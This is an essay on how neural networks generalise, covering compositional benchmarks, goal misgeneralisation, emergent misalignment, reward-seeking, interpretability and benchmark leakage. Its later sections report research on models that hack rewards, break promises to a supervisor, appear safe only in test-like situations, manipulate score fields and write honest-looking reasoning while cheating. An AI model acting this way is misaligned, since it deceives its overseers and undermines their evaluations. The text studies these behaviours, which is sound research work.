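Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, put the question to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and were then standard for translation. Their test, SCAN, has a miniature language of 13 words and 20,910 commands, and the network must turn each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means: turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and test in several ways:

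| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that require up to 22 actions | All that require 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" on its own, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" on its own, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random split, training on even 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy on the rest. Anyone who tested only on that split would have concluded that the networks had mastered the language. Choosing a different network design from the 180 tried could not have improved the other results, because each figure in the table is already the best score any of them achieved on that test.

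The results for "turn left" and "jump" differed because of how often each action appeared in other commands' answers during training. Turning left appeared in many, such as the answer to "walk left", while jumping appeared only in the answer to "jump" itself. In one network, the vectors for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73 (1 means the same direction), but the vector for "jump" had a similarity of at most 0.15 to that of any other training command. The network therefore did not apply what it had learned about other verbs to "jump".

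On the length split, networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The "jump" test may be unfair, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalisation. A learner who has seen "jump" only on its own has no proof that it combines with "twice" as "walk" does. People would assume it does because they already know how verbs work. Lake and Baroni accepted that a network might lack this evidence, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with eight added examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could generalise, but they needed dozens of examples, whereas someone who had grasped the rule would need one or two.

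*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) removed the unfamiliar word and tested new arrangements of words that had all occurred in longer commands. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this produced considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, though their errors showed no systematic pattern.

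### New words and new structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved closer to natural language by training networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. It deliberately leaves some combinations out of the 24,155 training examples, then tests the networks on 21 kinds of these new combinations.

Some tests put a known word into a known structure. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Other tests require a new structure. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Further tests nest clauses more deeply than any training sentence.

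The three architectures, one of them a transformer, scored 96 to 99% on an ordinary test set and 16 to 35% on the new combinations. Accuracy on new structures was zero or close to it. Scores on the new combinations had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across random seeds, while ordinary test scores hardly varied. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Training on 100 examples of each new word instead of one significantly raised accuracy on the tests of known structures, the only tests this change could affect.

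*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the easier tests as filling in fixed templates. A network could therefore pass them without having anything like a grammar.

The failures on new structures are harder to interpret. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of how the formulas are written profoundly affect the scores, so COGS may not measure what networks understand. For example, the formulas number each person, thing and event by its word's position in the sentence, so long sentences can require numbers that are rare or absent in training. Kim and Linzen had checked for this in the deeply nested sentences. Only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure but the wrong numbering, whereas in 90.3% the network stopped too early. This answers one objection about format, but a score near zero still doesn't prove that a network understands nothing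 of such sentences.

A third benchmark, CFQ, keeps the frequencies of individual parts similar in training and test while making their combinations as different as possible. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) reports that CFQ's creators found a strong negative correlation between the difference in combinations and accuracy. Networks seem to lose accuracy gradually as combinations become less familiar.

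### Practice on many invented languages

In 2018 Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many small learning problems with similar rules. They did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), training an ordinary transformer on a long series of tasks, each with its own invented language. In each task, the network received a few instructions with their answers, which were rows of coloured symbols, and then had to answer new instructions. A word like "dax" might mean a red circle in one task and "three times" in the next, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work them out from the examples and combine them.

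Lake and Baroni gave a similar task to 25 people. The people and the network each got about four fifths of the answers right. They also made similar mistakes, though this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in the network's training answers.

On versions of SCAN and COGS, the method nearly solved the tests that put known words into new positions, but it still failed on SCAN's length split and on the new sentence structures in COGS. These results make sense if we treat each whole task as a single example. A new invented language is then an i.i.d. draw from the same distribution as the training languages, so the network only has to generalise in the ordinary way, but an answer longer than any in training falls outside that distribution. The method prepares a network well for kinds of novelty that the designer can foresee and generate in bulk.

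### Images that share fewer attributes with the training data

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) varied how new the combinations were. They trained over 5,000 image-recognition models on six collections of pictures with known attributes, such as size, shape and colour. In each collection, they reserved some values of every attribute and limited how many reserved values a training picture could have.

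Suppose there are three attributes and a test picture has reserved values for all of them. If training pictures may have at most two reserved values, the closest training picture matches the test picture on two attributes. If they may have only one, it matches on one. If they may have none, the network has never seen any of the test picture's values.

Almost every model was perfect on ordinary held-out pictures, and none did well on pictures with unseen attribute values. On new combinations of familiar values, accuracy usually fell as the overlap with training pictures shrank. On two of the collections, most models scored about 100% when test pictures matched training pictures on at least two attributes, but struggled when the overlap could be as small as one. Training for up to 240 times as long did not change these results, and models pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than those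 trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues selected models by their scores on ordinary held-out data, and found that selection rules designed to favour new combinations worked no better.

Changing the architecture helped much more. A separate sub-network for each attribute improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points over the strongest standard family, but made the model several times larger. A smaller design, which separates only the first layer, improved accuracy by about 23 points over a standard small network and was at most 16% larger than that network. Both designs build in the assumption that, say, colour is irrelevant to shape, and both require someone to know and label the attributes first.

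In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) found similar failures with transformations of objects on a grid, such as moving and rotating them. Their 28 basic transformations form about 17 million sequences of five. Networks that did well on the sequences used in training consistently failed on new combinations, and larger networks were not much better.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a theorem about part of what a successful network must look like. The theorem covers networks that turn an image into a vector and then identify each attribute with a linear classifier. To count as successful, the network's vectors must leave room for every combination of attributes, a classifier trained on any permitted set of combinations must be right on every combination, and retraining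 on another permitted set must not change the classifier's probabilities.

For attributes with two values each, these demands imply that every image's vector is a sum of one part per attribute. Changing the colour shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the object is, and this shift is at right angles to the shifts for other attributes. A colour classifier trained on red cars and blue buses therefore works on a red bus, because changing the vehicle doesn't affect the colour score. Ten such attributes give 1,024 combinations, and the proof covers training sets of just 11 if they consist of one starting combination and the ten that differ from it in a single attribute.

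The third demand is an ideal that useful networks may meet only roughly. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP and two other families of vision models partly have this structure, and that models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

### Facts in two steps

Language models have a similar problem combining stored facts. A model may have stored the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to output the year Barack's wife was born unless it writes out the intermediate step. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that an ordinary transformer looks up the first fact in its early layers, but the later layers have not learned to look up the second fact from that result. A transformer that reuses the same weights at every layer can avoid this problem because the weights that store the facts are available again in the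 later layers.

He, Zhang and colleagues trained such transformers on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They included every fact in training but kept 2,000 of them out of the two-step training questions. The test asked two-step questions about those 2,000 facts, so the transformers had to combine known facts in new ways.

The network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the intermediate entity ("Michelle") for the new questions, but its answers to them became reliable only after about a million steps. Researchers call this late success grokking, and anyone who stopped training once the network had fitted its data would not have seen it.

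With better data coverage, the network reached the same result much sooner. When each of the 2,000 facts also occurred in two-step training questions, as the first step in some and the second in others, the network answered the new combinations after about 300,000 training steps. When the facts occurred only as the second step, it also reached high accuracy, but without recovering the intermediate entity.

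The researchers then taught the networks 2,000 further facts. Networks that recovered the intermediate entity could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a question, but not as the second. Networks that had reached high accuracy in another way could not immediately use a new fact in either step, though their earlier test scores were comparable.

### Long chains of operations

To carry out a chain of known operations, a network has to do each one correctly and keep track of the result. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a language model for this with reinforcement learning, in which the training algorithm rewards correct answers. They trained one version of the model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on chains, such as inserting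 4 at one position, deleting the first number and then inserting 5.

Training on single operations often improved those operations but did not reliably help with chains of them. Models trained on chains got substantially better at chains, and usually improved as much on single operations as models trained on those directly. When the task required combining the results of separate branches, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations fell almost to zero as problems got larger, even though it performed each operation nearly perfectly.

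Accumulated small errors explain some of this. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time will complete a chain of 30 without a mistake only 55% of the time. The intermediate results in a chain may also look unlike anything in the single exercises. Testing on held-out single operations would not reveal either problem.

He, Li and colleagues trained models on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. Reinforcement learning generalised to longer problems better than supervised training on worked solutions, but accuracy on chains still dropped as the chains got longer.

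Larger models can go further before they fail. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, two frontier models that newer ones have since replaced. Each problem involves a hidden logical formula. The model receives 32 examples and the terms found so far, and must cancel the effect of all those terms to find the next one. As the number of terms grows, the task requires more computation but no more examples.

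| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Both models evidently had a correct method, since they could write a program that solved the problem, but without tools they could not carry out the procedure reliably over many steps. This failure hardly matters on tasks like this one when the model can run code, but it matters more when nobody can express the steps as a program.

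### Whether orderly representations are enough

McCoy and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that trained networks develop something like Smolensky's tensor products without being designed to. They train a simple model, consisting only of word vectors, role vectors and rules for combining them, to imitate a network's internal vectors. Then they feed the imitations into the rest of the network and check whether its output changes. In small networks of several types and in seven large language models, the output usually stayed much the same. They could also edit the structure. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer.

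In one test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the imitation on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the imitation still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This combination was new only to the imitation, because the language model had surely been trained on many sentences with scientists as subjects. The test therefore shows that the model's representations are systematic for combinations in its training data, but not that the model can handle combinations absent from that data.

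The two-step experiments show that a network can have the right representation and still fail. When the second step was a new fact, the networks recovered the correct intermediate entity but could not use it. Camposampiero and colleagues also cite work in which compositional representations were not enough, because networks memorised or took shortcuts. In the tensor example, even if the first column holds the subject perfectly, a later layer that has learned to respond only to certain subjects will fail on a new one.

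An and Du report a closer link. In small transformers trained on SCAN-like commands with random noise words, they measured how well the vectors for "jump" and "twice" predict the vector for "jump twice". The prediction error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations, and training the networks to reduce this error raised accuracy. The measure is questionable, though, because An and Du define the phrase's vector as the average of its words' vectors, so a perfect prediction is possible for any network, even one that processes "twice" incorrectly.

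The results most plausibly mean that orderly representations are necessary for fully reliable generalisation, at least under conditions like those of Uselis and colleagues, but do not guarantee it. The results also do not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who accepted that a network might implement a system of symbols.

### Whether the tests measure reasoning

*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) argues that the standard tests are too simple. A SCAN command already lists the actions and their order, so the network only has to translate it. The actions also hardly affect one another. The paper makes similar objections to COGS and to Lake and Baroni's 2023 work.

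Their alternative, TranSGrid, shows a network two six-by-six boards of digits and asks for a series of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves shift or swap rows and columns or rotate small blocks, and any series that works counts as correct. Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million puzzles of up to nine moves. They then compared an ordinary test set with puzzles that contain groups of moves whose effects partly cancel. The largest network gave these results with a single answer per puzzle:

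| Test | Solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79.6% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% |
| TranSGrid, hardest third (9 to 12 moves) | 15.8% |
| TranSGrid, with most moves confined to separate parts of the board | 78.4% |
| TranSGrid, with all moves but the last given | 65.3% |

The gap between the ordinary test and TranSGrid also appears for puzzles of up to nine moves, so length alone does not explain it. Qi and colleagues conclude that the standard tests leave out two kinds of reasoning, discovering rules about how actions interact and inferring a plan from a goal. They say that accuracy returns to roughly the level of the ordinary test when either kind is no longer needed. This is true when the moves are separated, but when all moves but the last are given, it is true only if the network may offer eight answers, in which case it solves 78.4% of the puzzles.

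The drop can also be described more simply as distribution shift, since Qi and colleagues built the difficult puzzles around 12 handwritten patterns of moves that are presumably much rarer in the training puzzles. Whether the missing ability counts as reasoning is a matter of interpretation. Size did help here, unlike in COGS and COGITAO. The smallest network, with about 1 million parameters, solved 16.1% of TranSGrid, while the largest, with 88 million, solved 55.3%.

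Their criticism makes success on SCAN less impressive, because a network that can work out "jump twice" may still be unable to plan. But failing to work it out is still a problem, even if the test requires no planning.

### What a better held-out split would detect

Most of these failures came to light through held-out data, because the researchers chose what to hold out. Each failure calls for its own split:

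| Failure | Split that exposes it |
|---|---|
| A known word or attribute in a new setting | Keep that pairing out of training |
| Longer or more deeply nested cases | Train on short cases and test on long ones |
| Facts stored but not combined | Keep some facts out of all two-step training questions |
| Operations mastered singly but not in chains | Test on whole chains |

Researchers can only make such a split if they know what the parts are. Camposampiero and colleagues could reserve shapes and colours because every picture came with labels. Ordinary photographs have no complete list of attributes, and researchers cannot hold out a combination that nobody has thought of. It is also hard to be sure that a combination is new to a language model trained on web text, so many experiments use invented words and facts.

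The score also applies only to the kind of novelty in the split. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network would score very well on a split that puts known words into new positions and very poorly on one that requires longer answers. Even within one kind, a large test set can be less informative than its size suggests, as when many patients come from only a few hospitals. COGS has 1,000 test sentences for each of its 21 kinds of combination, but many kinds depend on a single chosen word, such as "hedgehog".

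Finally, a network can pass a well-designed split for the wrong reason. Two-step networks that never recovered the intermediate entity still did well on the held-out combinations. Their weakness appeared only when He, Zhang and colleagues taught them new facts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because it must stop for both, the system may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. It would still score perfectly on every test of when an ordinary car should stop, including tests with new combinations of streets, lights and people. But if engineers reuse the system in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights, it may no longer stop for pedestrians.

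## Experiments on which rule a network has learned

The driving system that represented pedestrians as red lights lacked what researchers often call semantic generalisation, though they use the phrase in several ways.

### Meanings of "semantic"

Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, ranks six kinds of generalisation from least to most abstract. The first is generalisation to new samples from the same population. The next four are generalisation to new populations, to new domains in which the rule linking inputs to answers changes, to new tasks, and to new kinds of data, such as sound instead of images. The most abstract is generalisation to "scopes", by which Rohlfs means complex applications that require semantic understanding.

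In *What makes domain generalization hard?*, Madan, You and colleagues (2022) use the word for something much more concrete. Their benchmark, SemanticDG, consists of 15 sets of photorealistic indoor scenes with the same layout, in which only the lighting, materials or viewpoint changes. Recognition models did well with new lighting but had difficulty with new materials and viewpoints, whereas people did equally well on all three.

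Semantic generalisation here means applying the intended rule, not a feature that merely accompanied it, and it can fail at any of Rohlfs's levels. For example, in discussing generalisation to new populations, Rohlfs reports that some popular classifiers misidentify a lion on a city block. If those classifiers had learned to rely on grassland in the background, the error would also be a semantic failure.

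However, whether a feature is wrong depends on the purpose. Madan and colleagues built a network that uses the surrounding scene to recognise objects in unfamiliar materials or from unfamiliar angles, and it beat earlier methods by more than 18%. Relying on context in the same way could easily mislead a network about the lion.

### Equal loss, different rules

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a low test loss leaves much of a language model's behaviour undetermined. Their clearest case is an artificial language whose strings, such as aabb, are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define the language: each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b.

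They trained small transformers on all such strings of up to 256 letters, then gave them every possible string of eight letters to complete. Only five of these 256 prompts, from aaaaaaaa to aaaabbbb, can begin a valid string. The other 251 either break the second rule already or cannot reach equal numbers without breaking it. A model can still follow the first rule on these prompts by adding letters until the numbers match.

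The loss is an average over strings, weighted by how often each occurs, so a prompt that never occurs does not affect it. Two models can therefore reach the same minimal loss and complete such prompts quite differently.

To show this in practice, Reizinger and colleagues trained two more versions with extra examples of impossible prompts. The added completions always left one letter too many in one version and made the numbers equal in the other.

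| Training | Validation loss | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With unequal completions added | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With equal completions added | 0.0199 | 83% |

The third version happens to have the lowest loss, so choosing by validation loss would have favoured it here. But the differences in loss are tiny compared with the differences in behaviour, and the theory allows the losses to be equal.

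The 43.7% is an average over 20 runs, which ranged from 34% to 63%. An untrained network scores zero, so ordinary training creates some tendency to equalise the letter counts, although the loss does not reward it on these prompts. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the tendency to inductive bias. A higher figure would not obviously be better, since a person who saw abbb might reasonably call it a mistake and leave it alone.

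Their second case concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. They start with a theoretical model that provably has this ability, and adjust it so that after long prompts made of examples, its second most likely answer becomes slightly more likely than the best one. Such prompts become exponentially rarer in the training distribution as they get longer, so the adjustment's effect on the expected loss can be made arbitrarily small. This construction does not show that training would ever produce such a model.

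The third case is fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a new task. Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters and then respond differently to the new training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers with the same loss before fine-tuning differed by 10% in accuracy afterwards.

### Agents that keep their skill and miss the goal

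In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcut learning" for cases where a network relies on features that predict the answer in the training data but aren't the ones people wanted it to use. The pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital is a typical case. When reinforcement learning trains an agent (a network that chooses actions), the shortcut can be a wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably in levels it had never seen. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles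 and ran to the end of the level, generally passing the coin by.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent does nothing sensible in the new setting. Their formal definition requires that the agent's reward is low and that its behaviour fits the pursuit of some other goal better than it fits a mechanism with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability of goal-directed behaviour as 99.99% for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

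An agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its raw score can be fairly high. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more random placement helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

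Such a small amount of variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The experiments do not show how to predict how much variation a task needs.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal matches the right one imperfectly in training. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless.

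*AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (Krueger, 2021), a thesis by one of the CoinRun researchers, concludes that high benchmark scores are often good evidence of an AI system's capabilities but not of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its users intend. The CoinRun experiment supports this distinction, since the agent's skill carried over to the new levels almost intact.

### Narrow training with broad effects

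Language models can learn a broader rule than their trainers intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a forum post that reviews this research, the models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

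One interpretation of the result is that insecure code fits at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful". A held-out set of coding tasks would not distinguish them, because a network following either rule would write insecure code on those tasks.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later studied reward hacking, where a model obtains the reward without doing the task, for instance by cheating on the tests that check its code. They trained a model in production coding environments and found that reward hacking there led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors elsewhere. Three measures helped: preventing the hacking, giving the model varied safety training, and wording the training prompts so that the hacking no longer conflicted with the instructions.

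Replications have given less clear results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the work with open models and found consistent reward hacking, but severe misalignment on only some of the tests. Taylor and colleagues, in another study that the forum post describes, fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant hacks its reward. The hacking spread to tasks unlike those in training, but only some of the models became misaligned in other ways. The broad effects are evidently real, but nobody can yet predict from the training data alone which model will show them.

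### Models that follow the grader

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores its outputs. The model may learn to do what the developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both rules produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second rule reward-seeking and found a way to measure it:

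1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. The more the behaviour changed in line with the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model.

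The opposition between grader and leadership matters because, when the documents in early trials described only one authority, the models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right one, though a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

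They then applied the method to successive stages of a training run of o3, an older OpenAI model. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
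|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

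The run had no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. The increase was also weaker and less certain on some sets of coding tasks, perhaps because the models recalled the documents less often there. None of the other explanations that Højmark and colleagues examined, such as later stages absorbing the documents better, accounted for the increase. They found a similar result when they compared a model trained to hack its rewards with the original. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points in the hacking model and 33 in the original.

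Several recent papers try to explain why reinforcement learning would have this effect. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to show that a trait spreads if it is correlated with reward, even if it is not part of the reward function. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions each, traits that tended to accompany good actions became more common and those that tended to accompany bad ones became rarer, as the equation predicts.

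The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for the speed of such changes. With each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

share of attempts that show it × its average advantage in reward.

A behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.2 therefore gains as fast as one that appears in 2% with an advantage of 1. The report found that the product of frequency and advantage is a better predictor of how behaviours change than their frequency alone before reinforcement learning.

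*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training may help reward-seeking to spread. Suppose a model practises on 100,000 tasks. If they are of ten equally common kinds, a habit useful for only one kind is reinforced on 10,000 tasks. If they are of 1,000 kinds, it is reinforced on only 100. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, can be reinforced on all 100,000 tasks in both cases, provided what the model learns on one kind carries over to the others. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

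Varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun because an agent that always runs to the right loses reward when the coin moves, so training can correct it. But a model that correctly anticipates the grader loses no reward, however varied the tasks are. If the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, training pushes the model further towards what the grader rewards.

### Adding test cases that separate the rules

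A defender of held-out testing can reply that all these failures can be fixed simply by adding cases on which the rival rules give different answers. This is correct for CoinRun. Once someone suspects that the agent just runs to the right, it is easy to move the coin, and everyone agrees on what the agent should do. In the warehouse, a few fragile parcels without red stickers would expose a network that had only learned to detect the stickers.

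But such a test excludes only the rival rules that somebody has thought of. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not simply seeking the coin, but it did not show whether the agent was running to the right or towards the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time.

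Developers could look for rival rules by training several networks with different random seeds and finding inputs on which they disagree. This should catch some cases of underspecification, but it would probably have missed the problem in CoinRun, where networks learned the wrong goal consistently across seeds.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, report a similar problem on a mathematical test function. Far from the training data, groups of networks were confidently wrong even on inputs whose correct output could be determined from the data, given the right family of rules. They conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is plausible as a condition for being exactly right everywhere, but it is too strict as a condition for being useful, since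 they acknowledge that a model can be highly accurate without meeting it.

Someone also has to know which rule the designer intended. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This test revealed which rule the agent had learned, but whether the choice was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about lines or about yellow things, since the training reward was the same either way.

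A further difficulty is that capable language models may recognise a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. They therefore used fine-tuning to change what the models had learned about the grader, rather than just stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied related shortcuts in four controlled environments. Language models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, and to manipulate a score field they could access. In some cases their ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. The researchers could test for each shortcut separately because they had built the environments with those shortcuts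 in mind.

### Inspecting the network's internals

Two rules that produce the same behaviour on every available test may still involve different computations inside the network. This is promising because inspecting those computations might reveal a wrong rule before the network receives an input where the error matters.

The CoinRun agent had two parts: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Anyone who looked at these estimates would have had good reason to doubt that the agent valued the coin. But they would also have expected the agent to stay at the wall, where the estimates peaked. Instead it walked straight through the wall, because the actor and the critic had learned different wrong rules.

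Researchers have more general tools for language models. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview describes persona vectors, which researchers find by comparing a model's internal activity on examples with and without a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers can use the difference to strengthen or weaken the trait, but it does not explain everything the model represents about a complex idea like "evil". Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. They could in principle reveal reward-seeking in a model whose behaviour looks harmless.

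Some of these methods already detect what the model's written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Written reasoning can also be misleading. In the replication with open models, a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour led to models that hacked the task while their reasoning described an honest solution.

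Researchers who inspect a network still have to think of the rival rule, because they will not look for signs of a grader unless they suspect that the grader matters. The tools that detect such signs are often classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they too may respond to a feature that merely accompanied the right label. A network can also represent something without using it, as the experiments with two-step facts showed. The best evidence therefore comes from changing the network's internal activity and observing the effect. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that it had been using that representation to earn reward.

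## Evaluations of large language models

Most people who choose a language model cannot inspect its internals, so they rely on test scores. Those scores can mislead if the test questions were in the training data.

### Leaked test questions

Developers train language models on a large share of the public web. Researchers usually publish benchmarks there, and the questions then spread to papers, forums and code repositories. Splitting a benchmark at random does not produce a held-out test set if both parts are online, because a question that leaks into the training data is in effect a training case.

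Suppose a model can work out the answers to half the questions on a test, but 30% of the questions leaked into its training data and it reproduces all of those answers. It then scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%.

Developers can search their training text for long strings of words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders rarely have access to the training text, but they can compare scores on two sets of questions, only one of which could have leaked. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes an exam with 2,700 public expert-level questions and a private set for measuring overfitting to the public ones. With 500 private questions, a gap of less than about five points could be due to chance. A larger gap could come from leaks or from adaptive overfitting.

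Another comparison uses publication dates. In *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024), researchers gave a mathematics exam to two models whose training data ended in October 2023. Because the answers to that exam might have leaked, they repeated the test with an exam that did not appear online until May 2024.

Rewording the questions can also reveal memorisation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the published wording of benchmark questions with alternative wordings, and finds that the published wording neither systematically helps nor hurts the models. If the models had mostly memorised the exact text, they should have done better on it. They could still have memorised the answers in a way that lets them answer reworded questions.

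A leak can even be mistaken for a discovery. In October 2025 OpenAI celebrated GPT-5's supposed solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Internazionale's *L'ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) recounts that the model had found solutions already in the literature. A website had listed the problems as open because the person who ran it didn't know about those solutions.

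### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Freshly written questions are the best protection against leaks. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Contributors sometimes took a problem from their unpublished notes, but more often modified one from a recent paper.

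For example, one problem starts from a published calculation about a black string, an elongated black hole, in five-dimensional spacetime, and asks for a particular time in the four-dimensional case. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, write a program that handles points where the equations break down, and read off a number. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

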